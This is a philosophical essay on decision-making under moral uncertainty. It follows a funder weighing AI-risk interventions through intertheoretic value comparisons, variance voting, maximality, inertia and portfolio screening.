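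The two theories also give different reasons for helping people, and it would be fitting to react to them differently. Someone might be disappointed to learn that her family matters less, but feel a sense of connection if she learns that strangers matter more. If amplified theories are possible, a theory consists of more than its ranking of gambles, and the arbitrary-unit argument fails.

The proposal borrows from a debate about mass. Some philosophers think the basic facts about mass are relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others think each object has its own amount of mass, which explains the relations. Only the second group can easily say how our world would differ from one where everything had twice as much mass. If options similarly have their own amounts of choiceworthiness, two theories can rank them identically but differ in how much is at stake.

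Critics may object to adding abstract properties to the world. MacAskill and colleagues answer that someone who already believes in moral facts has little reason to reject moral properties. They concede that theories involving such properties may not be comparable with theories that don't.

The funder also can't determine k from a universal scale. One proposal is that she treat each value of k as a separate moral theory and divide her credence among these theories using ordinary moral arguments, changing her existing beliefs no more than the arguments require. The choice of unit then becomes another moral question she is uncertain about.

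MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that there can be several reasonable ways to compare value across moral theories. His later book with Bykvist and Ord illustrates this with Harry, who is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. On the ordinary view, human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, and the chicken scores 99 and the vegetarian meal 10. If animals and humans matter equally because animals matter more than the ordinary view implies, the chicken scores −9,900. If they matter equally because humans matter less, the chicken scores −0.99 and the vegetarian meal about zero. A 1% credence in the first kind of equality is then enough to make the vegetarian meal the better choice, while the second kind would require a credence of about 99%.

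The funder could likewise think that both values of k are reasonable. If w is 100 and she divides her suffering-focused credence evenly between them, the average k is about 13.5. A's expected total is then −0.9 and C's is 85.4. C has the higher total even if she gives only 17% of that credence to the higher value. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the comparison with the higher stakes will usually decide the result, but worries about fanaticism if its credence is very small. Here C comes out ahead if the higher value has about 3.5% of the funder's total credence, which is small but not negligible.

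The average also depends on which view's scores she holds fixed. In that calculation, she fixed the scores on the total and person-affecting views. She could instead fix the suffering-focused scores and multiply the scores on the other two views by 1/k, which is 3.75 or 0.0375. The average of 1/k is 1.89, which gives A a total of 96.4 and C a total of 14.7. This reverses the earlier result, even though the two possible comparisons and the even split between them are unchanged.

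The advice to change existing beliefs as little as possible suggests that the funder should hold fixed the view she started with. She would then choose C if she started with the total view and A if she started with the suffering-focused view. Two funders with identical credences today could therefore choose differently because of what they used to believe, which is hard to accept if the right comparison is an objective fact.

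### Comparisons that depend on the decision-maker

Constructivists think that comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what to do, guided by norms for forming beliefs, and do not exist independently of the people who are uncertain. This view avoids the need for a universal scale of moral properties and makes it less surprising that two funders with different histories might use different values of k.

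For example, one norm might be to keep existing beliefs unless there is a reason to give them up. Suppose the funder began with the total view, then read accounts of torture and came to suspect that suffering was much worse than she had thought. She should keep the value of happiness fixed, which gives k the higher value. If she instead came to doubt that creating happiness was as important as she had thought, she should keep the badness of suffering fixed, which gives k the lower value.

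MacAskill and colleagues reject a related proposal by the philosopher Jacob Ross, which works backwards from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. They think it reverses the order of explanation. Someone who gives Singer's view some credence should donate to charity because so much is at stake if he is right, but Ross's proposal explains the stakes by the fact that she should donate. Constructivists can partly answer this objection by appealing to norms that don't already assume a verdict about donating. But if people can deliberate perfectly and still settle on different values of k, the expected value lost to screening can differ between people with the same credences.

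Makins proposes using the decision-maker's own desires to compare value across moral theories. The funder would ask how strongly she would want each intervention if she supposed a given view were true. Because all the desires are hers, they can be measured on the same scale. This method also works for moral codes like the Ten Commandments, which don't assign numbers to options, and Makins argues that it avoids swamping.

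The proposal concerns whether a person's choices serve her aims, so it allows her to balance moral views against self-interest. A funder who wouldn't care much about distant suffering, even if she were sure it had moral priority, could give the suffering-focused view a very low k without being irrational in this sense. MacAskill and colleagues object to measuring moral stakes by how strongly someone is disposed to blame people, because this depends partly on personality. Measuring stakes by desires raises a similar worry, particularly when a funder is deciding how to help other people.

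*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* presents objections to all the main accounts but also gives reason for optimism. It favours an approach by the philosopher Jennifer Carr that doesn't require comparisons between theories. A person assigns probabilities directly to how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the true morality turns out to be. The funder would no longer need three columns, but she would still have to judge how bad preventing extinction might be compared with how good it might be. Choosing those numbers would again raise the question of what k should be.

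### Giving each theory an equal say

Variance voting is MacAskill and colleagues' method for theories that have no common unit. It is meant to make a theory's influence depend on its credence, without favouring theories whose scores happen to use larger numbers.

Ted Lockhart earlier proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. This gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option at one extreme or the other. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Her remaining 1% is in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and most other acts are fine. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible options, lying on the second theory is as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony on the first, so she shouldn't lie even to stop a murderer from finding her family.

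Variance voting uses all of a theory's scores, not just the highest and lowest. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically are from their average. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for it. The first is that a theory that scores every option equally has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from scoring them equally. The second is that, given complete uncertainty about how a person's credences will be divided among theories, variance voting ensures that a tiny increase in credence in any theory improves the expected decision by the same amount, judged by that theory.

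For the funder's five options, including doing nothing, the standard deviations are 38.5 on the total view, 15.9 on the suffering-focused view and 8.4 on the person-affecting view. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, and then weighting by credence, gives:

| Intervention | Expected total with equal variance |
|---|---|
| A: preventing extinction by AI | 1.40 |
| C: preventing conflict between AI systems | 0.55 |
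| D: AI incident reporting | 0.33 |
| B: treaty slowing AI development | 0.31 |
| Doing nothing | 0 |

A still ranks first of the four interventions, and screening loses 61% of its value. The treaty falls from second place to last because giving the theories equal variance multiplies the person-affecting scores by about 4.6 relative to the total view, but the suffering-focused scores by only 2.4.

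But the total and person-affecting views already share a scale, so MacAskill and colleagues would not equalize them separately. Their method groups comparable theories and matches the spread of the group's scores to the spread of the remaining theory's scores. If the funder pools the scores on these two views, with doing nothing at zero on both, k is about 2.1. On the original scale, A then totals 44.7, the treaty 27.6 and C 17.0. The treaty is back in second place, and the loss from screening is 62%.

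They don't think equalizing variance shows how comparable theories really compare. If only humans matter on one theory and animals matter as well on another, a natural comparison gives humans the same value on both, so more is at stake on the second. Equalizing the variance would instead lower the value of humans on the second theory to offset the value of animals. It would also have strange implications for someone who gradually lost his moral beliefs. As he stopped caring about art and then about other people, his own happiness would have to become more important to compensate, until he decided that nothing mattered at all.

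Some theories rank options without giving the sizes of the gaps between them. MacAskill and colleagues assign these theories scores based on each option's position in the ranking, then apply variance voting. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that such scores add information the theories don't contain. The paper also questions whether a sensible theory could be so uninformative. Such a theory would rank donating $5,000 above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the gap between donating and bombing is larger than the gap between the two donations. These objections don't apply to equalizing variance for the funder's views, which do give the sizes of the gaps.

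A more serious problem is that her five-option menu is a simplification. Suppose she adds a reckless project that scores −1,000 on the total view and 0 on the others. She would never choose it, but adding it raises the standard deviation on the total view from 38.5 to 388, which shrinks the normalized scores of all the other options on that view. If she equalizes the three views separately, C now totals 0.50 and A only 0.25, which reverses her decision. Normalizing over every possible option would prevent this, but she would then need to decide what counts as a separate option and how much weight to give each.

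## Whether incomparability would justify the restriction

Suppose the sceptics are right, and there is no fact about how value on the total view compares with value on the suffering-focused view. The funder might conclude that she should leave work to prevent extinction (A) alone and fund something that every view supports. Her reasoning would be:

1. The units of the total view and the suffering-focused view cannot be compared.
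2. A is better than doing nothing on the total view and worse on the suffering-focused view, so overall it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing.
3. She should choose an intervention only if it is better overall than doing nothing.
4. So she should drop A.

The conclusion depends on both the first premise and the third. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first, but even someone who grants it has little reason to accept the third.

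### What it means for options to be incomparable

Incomparable options are not equally good. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 in salary would make banking better, but that seems too little to do so. Similarly, if the funder's views have no common unit, raising each of A's scores by one point, to 101, −19 and 11, would not make A better than doing nothing.

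Tarsney and colleagues argue that options are never incomparable in this way. Suppose a coin toss will decide the careers of two people. Under one plan, the coin decides which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under a rival plan, both become bankers if the coin lands tails, and both become artists with slightly better lives if it lands heads. The rival plan seems better for each person, who still has a 50% chance of each career but would have a better life as an artist. Yet if the two careers are incomparable, every possible result of the rival plan is incomparable with every possible result of the original, and it is hard to see how the rival plan could then be better.

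According to Tarsney and colleagues, the most natural reply is that a gamble can be better even if none of its possible results is better. This reply suits people who think that options are incomparable when several complete rankings are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. If each ranking adds up the value of the two lives, all of them favour the rival plan, although they disagree about which of its results is the good one. The funder can think of her own problem in the same way, since several values of k, the number by which she multiplies every suffering-focused score, may be acceptable and none uniquely correct.

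### Comparing the interventions with each other

If A is incomparable with doing nothing, the funder is required neither to choose A nor to do nothing. The third premise is stronger, since it implies that she must not choose A.

Work on conflict between AI systems (C) scores 92 points less than A on the total view and 50 points more on the suffering-focused view, so A and C are incomparable too. If the funder could keep only options that were better than every alternative, she would have to drop C because of A. If no two of her views share a unit, each of her four interventions is incomparable with the other three, and this rule would make her drop them all. Screening avoids this only because its first step compares each intervention with doing nothing and not with the other interventions.

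Dominance doesn't help the argument. It requires no common unit, so even someone who is completely sceptical about comparing theories can use it. But among the funder's five options, it rules out only doing nothing, which is the screen's baseline. C and incident reporting (D) are both better than that on every view. The funder therefore has a clear reason to do something, but no reason to prefer C to A.

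St Jules regards avoiding dominated options as a requirement of rationality, at least for consequentialists, who judge options by their results. St Jules also recommends portfolios that look better than doing nothing on every worldview, but treats insisting on this as more of a personal preference.

It is also easy to stretch dominance too far when a moral theory treats some options as incomparable. One might favour any option that some theory supports and no theory opposes. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, shows that this leads in circles. His example is a world leader with three policies:

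| Policy | Population and wellbeing | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 1 billion people at level 4, 1 billion at level 2 | Moderate |
| Conservation | 2 billion people at level 2 | None |
| Expansion | 5 billion people at level 2, 5 billion at level 1 | None |

The leader takes three theories seriously. On a person-affecting theory, mining is better than conservation, and expansion is incomparable with both because it involves a different number of people. On an environmentalist theory, conservation is better than expansion, and mining is incomparable with both because its damage cannot be weighed against its higher average wellbeing. On an egalitarian theory, expansion is better than mining, and conservation is incomparable with both because it has less total wellbeing but more equality. For each pair of policies, then, one theory favours one of them and no theory favours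 the other, so the leader would go from expansion to conservation, then to mining, and back to expansion.

MacAskill concludes that one option dominates another only if every theory either favours it or ranks the two as exactly equal. The first screening step has the same weakness as the looser principle, because it removes only options that some view ranks below the baseline. If the leader's current policy is always the baseline, exactly one alternative passes each time, and the leader could keep changing policy forever.

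### Maximality and inertia

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem, in which people can't assign exact probabilities. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children for an average of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, which save a young child's life for about $4,500. Although the bed nets seem clearly better, saving lives could make the future population larger or smaller, and either change could affect the distant future, including the risk of extinction. Mogensen doubts that the evidence supports exact probabilities for such effects, so a donor may have to consider a set of probabilities instead.

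The maximality rule permits an option unless a single alternative has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities under consideration. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the rule to Aumann's work in the 1960s and names Walley as its main advocate. Mogensen thinks the rule would allow a donor choosing between Make-A-Wish and another charity to give to either, because some reasonable probabilities favour Make-A-Wish.

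The funder can apply the same rule to her unknown scale. Multiplying the suffering-focused scores by k has the same effect on her ranking as multiplying her credence in that view by k relative to the others. Setting k at 4, for example, is like raising that credence from 20% to 50%. If every positive value of k is acceptable, maximality permits A, because A ranks first when k is low. It rules out doing nothing, because C is better whatever k is.

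The funder needs a further assumption to get from incomparability to screening. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, describes one that Bewley proposed in 1986. Bewley suggested that when uncertainty leaves people unable to compare their options, they keep the status quo unless something else is better on all the probabilities they consider, which he called inertia. If doing nothing is the status quo and each view's scores could be multiplied by any positive number, inertia removes the same interventions as the first step of screening, because a negative score on any view will outweigh the other views' scores if its multiplier is large enough.

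In the second step of Ortoleva's own model, the person ranks the options that beat the status quo on every set of probabilities, in one version by using a single set. Without a status quo, she would make the whole decision with that single set. The funder's equivalent of that set is her best estimate of k. If that estimate is 1, the funder would choose A if she had no status quo, so she chooses C only because she is attached to doing nothing.

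Ortoleva developed the model to explain status quo bias, people's tendency to favour whatever they already have, which is different from a preference for safety. In an experiment he describes, people who started with a bet at unknown odds tended to keep it when they could have exchanged it for one at known odds. Likewise, if the funder already pays for A, she should keep paying for it even though it is contested, because every alternative is worse on the total view. The model supports screening only if she treats doing nothing as the baseline, even when she is already funding something.

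Inertia can also mean turning down a sure gain. Mogensen discusses Elga's case of someone who will be offered two bets in quick succession. The first pays her $15 if a claim is false and loses her $10 if it is true. The second pays her $15 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false. If she takes both, she is sure to gain $5. But if her probabilities for the claim range from below 40% to above 60%, neither bet alone is better than refusing under every one of those probabilities. Maximality permits her to refuse both, which Mogensen counts as a drawback. Inertia requires her to refuse both if she considers them one at a time.

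*A note against the maximality rule*, a forum post, considers someone who thinks there is a 45% to 65% chance that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. Supporting a pause looks best at 65% and opposing it looks best at 45%, so maximality permits supporting it, opposing it or doing nothing. The post objects that only the two extreme probabilities affect this result. The same objection applies to inertia, which selects doing nothing. If supporting and opposing a pause have equal and opposite effects, doing nothing is never the single best option, and it ties with the other two only at 50%.

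### Causing harm and allowing it

Morality might give a better reason for favouring the baseline. If A leads to a future full of suffering, the funder will have helped to cause it, whereas if she does nothing and humanity dies out, she will have failed to stop a disaster that others caused. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and that we are mainly responsible for what we bring about. For example, a surgeon who can't tell whether an operation would help or harm a patient should usually not operate.

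These reasons could matter even to someone who accepts maximality. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that when maximality leaves several options open, people can choose between them on moral grounds other than total value. The funder might therefore accept that incomparability permits A but still reject A because of a duty not to harm.

Consequentialists reply that doing nothing is also an option with consequences. On the suffering-focused view, A is 20 points worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing is 30 points worse than C. None of the funder's three views, as she has described them, makes causing harm worse than allowing it, so she can't derive the third premise from them. St Jules concedes that a special test comparing options with doing nothing seems non-consequentialist, and that the distinction between acts and omissions may be shaky.

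The funder could add a view that includes a duty not to harm and give it some credence. If she can compare this view with the others, the duty will count for more the more likely it is and the more serious the violation. If she can't, the duty is one more consideration against A that she can't weigh against those in favour, so A remains incomparable with doing nothing.

It is also unclear whether the duty would apply to A. The surgeon has a particular patient, whose body she would cut open and who can refuse the operation. Any suffering that results from A would depend on what other people decide, perhaps centuries later. Almost everything people do could also harm someone. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, but people drive because the risk is small and the journey is useful. A plausible duty not to harm must allow people to weigh small risks against benefits in this way, which screening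 does not allow.

Responsibility may be a stronger reason for caution when someone spends other people's money, as governments do. But voters also blame governments that fail to prepare for a disaster, so officials can't avoid responsibility by doing nothing.

### When the scale is partly known

The funder may not know the right value of k but still be confident that it is not a million. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that economists had considered only two extremes in comparing different people's welfare, full comparability and none. Moral theories, like people's welfare, could be partly comparable.

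MacAskill and colleagues suggest a method for theories that leave some options unranked. Someone might think that being an outstanding clarinettist is better than being a mediocre philosopher, but have no way to rank being an excellent clarinettist against being an excellent philosopher. A coherent completion of their theory assigns a number to every option while preserving all the theory's existing rankings. One option is better overall if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every coherent completion of every theory they take seriously. When theories share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues use variance voting, which equalizes the spread of each theory's scores. But the funder can extend the idea of completions to this case by treating each acceptable value of k as a separate completion.

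The following table shows the results for three ranges, if the total and person-affecting views share a scale:

| Acceptable values of k | Expected total of A | Expected total of C | Permitted by maximality | Better than doing nothing on every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 49 to 37 | 10.6 to 28.6 | A | A, B, C, D |
| 1 to 10 | 49 to 13 | 10.6 to 64.6 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| 1 to 20 | 49 to −27 | 10.6 to 124.6 | A, B, C | B, C, D |

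With a range from 1 to 4, the funder can't say exactly how the views compare, but she doesn't need to, because A is the best option at every value in that range. The screen still removes A, and if she chooses C instead, she loses between 8.4 and 38.4 points. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) make a similar case for partial rankings in public policy. They argue that such rankings can lead to practical solutions even when people disagree about how much inequality matters, as they do over pandemics and the global environment.

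When the range extends to 10, A and C are each best at some values, so the funder may choose either. But A is still better than doing nothing at every value in the range, so the second premise of the argument for screening is false. She can't rank A against C, but that gives her no reason to exclude A.

Maximality also permits the treaty (B) here, although B is never the best option. A beats B when k is below 5.5 and C beats B when k is above about 4.2, but neither beats it for every value of k. Mogensen counts this as a fault in the rule. A stricter rule, which Levi proposed as E-admissibility and Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that are best for at least one value of k. It would leave the funder with A and C.

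Mogensen is reluctant to switch to the liberal rule, partly because of how people bet when they don't know the odds. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities supports both choices, so the liberal rule forbids the combination, while maximality allows it. Both rules still permit A.

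Only the range from 1 to 20 makes A incomparable with doing nothing. Maximality still permits A, while inertia would exclude it.

The funder could avoid ranges by picking one value of k and using it every time. MacAskill calls this the hard-line approach to incomplete theories and objects that an arbitrary first choice then determines every later one. This approach wouldn't lead the funder to screen, either. She would choose A if she picked 2, and if she picked 8 she would choose C for its higher expected total, without giving any view a veto.

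A complete sceptic might insist that every positive value of k is acceptable. MacAskill and colleagues give an example of what this would involve. Someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and can either save a hundred lives or prevent another person's headache. Her remaining credence is in a theory on which benefits to different people can't be compared. One completion of that theory gives preventing the headache a value of one trillion and saving the lives a value of 1. If she has to consider every such completion on every possible scale, she can't say that saving the lives is better.

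Variance voting avoids this result. Even on the completion most favourable to preventing the headache, the choice matters about equally on both theories once their scores have equal variance. Her credence in utilitarianism is 9,999 times higher, so she should save the lives. For the funder, matching the variance of the suffering-focused view to that of the other two gave a k of about 2.1, within the range from 1 to 4.

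### What would make screening necessary

Incomparability would rule out A only if the funder accepted values of k above 13.25, where A becomes worse than doing nothing. That threshold would rise to about 328 if she gave the suffering-focused view a credence of only 0.01 and divided the rest in the original proportions.

Some plausible ranges for k reach 13.25. With suffering weighted 100 times as heavily as happiness, k was about 0.27 or 26.7, depending on what the two views agree about. A funder who finds both comparisons acceptable can't rank A against doing nothing. To exclude A, she would still need a reason to favour doing nothing, and that reason would have to apply regardless of what she already funds.

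Even then, the funder would have no reason to exclude the treaty, because its expected total, 25.5 + k, is positive for every acceptable value of k. Screening removes the treaty because it scores −15 on the person-affecting view, but that view shares a scale with the total view, on which the treaty scores 60. To exclude the treaty too, she would have to deny that these views share a scale and allow that person-affecting scores might count about seven times as much as they do in her table.

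Maximality rules out incident reporting while the treaty is available, because the treaty has a higher expected total at every positive value of k. If the treaty is removed, incident reporting becomes permissible as long as k might be below about 0.34, because it beats C at those values. Mogensen notes that under maximality, whether an option is permissible can depend on which other options are available.

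The funder therefore still has to choose between C and incident reporting. The second step of screening is to pick the one with the higher expected total, but which one that is depends on k. She can't complete this step without a best estimate of k, and if she has one, she could have used it to compare A with doing nothing.

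## Screening single interventions or whole portfolios

So far the funder has spent her whole budget on one intervention and has tested each intervention on its own. If she can divide the money, testing them separately can leave every moral view worse off. Suppose she can afford both of these projects:

| | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 10 | −3 |
| Project 2 | −3 | 10 |
| Both projects | 7 | 7 |
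| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each project is worse than doing nothing on one of the two views. If she screens them one at a time, the veto meant to protect both views stops her from funding either project, although funding both would be 7 points better on each view.

This happens because the first step of screening uses only the signs of the scores, and the signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. MEC avoids the problem when effects add up, because a pair's expected total is then the sum of the two separate expected totals. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord allow the options to be single acts or whole plans.

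*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) describes an ethical case with the same structure. Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two people with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first raises one prisoner's current and lowers the other's by twice as much, and the second does the reverse. Many people think it is wrong to hurt one innocent person to spare another a somewhat greater pain, so each turn seems wrong by itself. Yet turning both dials helps both prisoners. Huemer argues that whether Mary acts permissibly can't depend on whether we count her behaviour as one action or two.

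Grants raise the same difficulty. If one organisation works on both extinction and AI conflict, a single grant to it might pass the screen, while its extinction team would fail on its own. Organisations could therefore get contested projects past the screen by bundling them with popular ones. Conversely, dividing a project more finely can make parts of it fail. Incident reporting passes as a whole, but a part of it that took engineers away from medical research might not.

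### Testing the whole budget

St Jules proposes testing the whole portfolio instead of each intervention. In one example, a donor worries that saving human lives will increase meat consumption, and that helping farmed animals could harm wild ones. No single project or pair of projects has a positive expected effect on humans, farmed animals and wild animals under every estimate the donor finds plausible, but a portfolio that spends 10% of the budget on human health, 40% on farmed animals and 50% on wild animals does. St Jules treats this test only as a personal preference, so on this view a funder who ignored it would not be irrational.

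The funder can apply the idea to extinction prevention (A) and work on AI conflict (C). Assume constant returns, so that half the money achieves half as much, and assume that neither intervention changes what the other achieves. If she spends a share a on A and the rest on C, the suffering-focused score is:

−20a + 30(1 − a) = 30 − 50a

This is zero or higher as long as A gets no more than 60% of the budget.

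| Budget | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Person-affecting view | Expected total | Loss compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 100 | −20 | 10 | 49 | 0% |
| 60% A, 40% C | 63.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 33.64 | 31% |
| 50% A, 50% C | 54 | 5 | 6 | 29.8 | 39% |
| All on C | 8 | 30 | 2 | 10.6 | 78% |
| All on incident reporting (D) | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6.9 | 86% |

Of all the portfolios that pass, the one with 60% on A and 40% on C has the highest expected total, and it reduces the loss from 78% to 31%. A portfolio with 44% on A, 32% on the treaty (B) and 24% on C also passes, since it is no worse than doing nothing on any view, and its expected total is about 32.6. Over three quarters of that budget goes to A and the treaty, which both fail when she tests them separately.

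An even split between A and C is also better than incident reporting on all three views. Incident reporting passes the original screen, and the funder chose it when her credence in the suffering-focused view was only 0.01. She therefore chose a dominated option. Screening only prevents her from choosing an option that is dominated by another on the list, and a list of single interventions leaves out mixtures.

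The change makes the outcome worse on the suffering-focused view, where spending everything on C is worth 30 points and the 60/40 portfolio is worth nothing. The share of expected value lost falls from 92% to 37% on the total view and from 80% to 32% on the person-affecting view. St Jules asks for portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every view, which is slightly stricter than the screen, so the funder would have to spend slightly less than 60% on A.

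A portfolio can make up for one intervention's harm on a view only if another available intervention does good on that view. Suppose she again gives a credence of 0.01 to the view that AI systems have a right to privacy. C scores −1 on that view and no intervention scores above zero, so any portfolio containing C fails. She could still put 12% into A, 28% into the treaty and 60% into incident reporting. That portfolio passes on all four views and has an expected total of about 17.3, compared with 6.8 for incident reporting alone.

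### When the funder has no common scale

The 60/40 portfolio also suits someone who doesn't know how the suffering-focused view compares with the other two. It scores zero on that view, so its expected total stays at 33.64 whatever number k she multiplies the suffering-focused scores by. No other division of the budget guarantees as much. C is also better than doing nothing at every positive value of k, but its total falls towards 4.6 as k approaches zero.

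The loss does change with k, because the best alternative changes. If k is 0.27, A is worth 51.9 and the portfolio loses 35% of that. If k is about 26.7, C is worth about 165 and the portfolio loses 80% of that, whereas the original screen would have selected C and lost nothing. If she knows that k is between 1 and 4, A has a higher total than the portfolio throughout that range, so she has no reason to hedge.

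Nicolas, a commenter on St Jules's post, made a more general objection. If value can be added across the views, a portfolio's expected total is the average of what each of its interventions would achieve with the whole budget, weighted by its share of the money. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best single intervention is at least as good as the portfolio, and it beats doing nothing whenever the portfolio does. The funder's best intervention is A when k is below 4.84 and C when k is above it. Nicolas asked why anyone would then hedge instead of backing the best intervention.

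St Jules replied that hedging is for cases where people can't add up the effects with fixed weights, for instance because they can't say how much animals matter compared with humans. Even someone who could add them might hedge to improve the odds of making some positive difference. St Jules also conceded that the illustration doesn't handle moral uncertainty well, because it effectively assumes a particular normalization. The funder's test doesn't need a normalization, because she applies it to each view separately and multiplying all of a view's scores by ten doesn't change their signs. She needs a common scale only to choose among the portfolios that pass.

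Nicolas's argument also depends on constant returns, which St Jules thinks are roughly realistic for small donors. A large funder's first grants may achieve the most. Suppose half the budget produces 90% of A's effects, good and bad, while C still has constant returns. An even split then scores 94, −3 and 10, for an expected total of 49.4, slightly more than the 49 from spending everything on A. MEC would recommend the split, although the split would fail the screen. Other projects have increasing returns. For example, half the money needed for a treaty might achieve nothing.

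### Getting the proportions right

To offset a harm, the funder has to know roughly how large it is. The 60% limit depends on A's harm and C's benefit on the suffering-focused view, both of which are guesses about the distant future. If A's harm were 25 points instead of 20, the 60/40 portfolio would score −3 and fail.

She could protect herself by planning for the worst figures she finds plausible. If h is the harm from A and c is the benefit from C, A can have at most c / (c + h) of the budget. The table shows what this caution costs if her original scores turn out to be right:

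| Worst plausible harm from A | Worst plausible benefit from C | Most she can spend on A | Expected total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 60% | 33.6 | 31% |
| 40 | 30 | 43% | 27.1 | 45% |
| 40 | 10 | 20% | 18.3 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 14.1 | 71% |

As the ranges widen, portfolio screening loses nearly as much expected value as screening one intervention at a time. If C might itself do harm on the suffering-focused view, it can't reliably offset harm from other interventions. This is also why Buhler doubts that animal welfare projects could reliably make up for any harm that preventing extinction does to animals.

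Another commenter estimated the proportions for two real charities. Saving a child from malaria might add one person to the population for 60 years, and that person might eventually eat enough to keep ten farmed animals alive at any time, for a total of 600 animal-years of farming. A dollar given to campaigns against battery cages was thought to move hens into better housing for about ten hen-years, which the commenter guessed was worth one animal-year of farming avoided. On these figures, giving the campaigns $600 would offset the harm to animals. That is about a fifth of the cost of saving a life, so the commenter suggested giving five dollars to malaria prevention for every dollar to the campaigns.

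St Jules liked the approach but worried that the campaigns could be bad for hens, at least in the short term, because more hens die in cage-free systems. The estimate also left out the child's descendants. If two charities with measurable short-term effects are this hard to balance, the funder is unlikely to find an exact ratio for A and C.

Interactions between projects make the estimates even harder. St Jules points out that a link between two uncertain effects can raise a portfolio's worst-case score. If each of two projects might score anywhere from −1 to 2, the pair could in principle score as low as −2. But if one always does well when the other does badly, the pair might be certain to score 1. A portfolio does worse if one project reduces what another can achieve. Suppose A left humans in firmer control, leaving less conflict between AI systems for C to prevent. If this cut C's benefit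 by a quarter, the 60/40 portfolio would score −3 on the suffering-focused view.

St Jules adds that people don't always have to hedge at the same time, since they or others may be able to deal with side effects later. This works better for some harms than others. Future donors can pay for animal welfare campaigns, but they may be unable to stop a civilisation that has already spread suffering across space.

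### Decisions made one after another

Funders rarely make all their grants at once. Suppose the application for Project 1 arrives in spring and the one for Project 2 in autumn. A funder who screens each application separately refuses both, even if she knew in spring exactly what the autumn application would contain.

Refusing both projects breaks a principle that Gustafsson uses against My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on whichever theory one finds most credible. The principle forbids following a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory one has any credence in. On each view, accepting both projects is 7 points better than refusing both, so applying the principle doesn't require comparing value across views.

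Gustafsson's proof doesn't cover screening. It applies to rules that avoid comparing theories, and assumes that when two theories disagree about two options, such a rule will follow the slightly more credible theory. My Favourite Theory does this, as does variance voting when it uses only the options available at the time, but screening may not. In Gustafsson's choice between a safe option and a one-sided one, both options score above zero on each theory, so both pass the first step if doing nothing is worth 0. With a common scale and 60% credence in the favoured theory, the second step picks the safe option, which is the right answer. Screening goes wrong in this example if the one-sided option is the baseline, because the safe option is worse than the baseline on the more credible theory. The spring and autumn projects show that screening can break the principle without such a baseline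 or any change in credence.

If she follows MEC and uses the same scale each time, she won't refuse both projects. As long as both views have some weight, the two projects' expected totals add up to a positive number, so at least one total is positive. But she could refuse both if she changed the scale in between. In spring, for example, she might count a point on the second view five times as heavily as a point on the first, and in autumn only a fifth as heavily. Gustafsson doubts that any way of choosing a scale is non-arbitrary, but suggests that MEC might still be the best approach because a fixed scale keeps people's choices consistent.

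The funder could instead screen whole plans and decide in spring to accept both projects. In autumn, she would then have to keep comparing her options with her position in spring. Adding Project 2 is 3 points worse on the first view than stopping after Project 1, so if she used her autumn position as the baseline, she would stop there. That would leave a result of −3 on the second view, which she meant to avoid.

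Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, rejects similar solutions for his pair of bets, which together guarantee a gain of $5. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is deciding whether to take the second bet. Her possible winnings and losses from it are the same whether she has already refused the first bet or was never offered it. Elga argues that refusing the second bet therefore can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other. Similarly, under the solution for the funder, two funders could face identical choices in autumn, with identical consequences, and get different advice because only one made a grant in spring.

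Some philosophers argue that people should stick to their plans because doing so satisfies more of their desires. Gustafsson objects that this can mean ignoring moral arguments they have learned since making the plan. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities, even when the evidence is thin. The corresponding hard-line advice for the funder would be to apply one value of k to every grant.

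### Duties that rule out offsetting

Unlike Sally, a funder might care about her own past because she feels responsible for harm she has caused. But some moral views don't let people make up for harming one person by helping another. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives enough money to fire safety to prevent at least as many deaths elsewhere. The donation clearly doesn't make the arson permissible.

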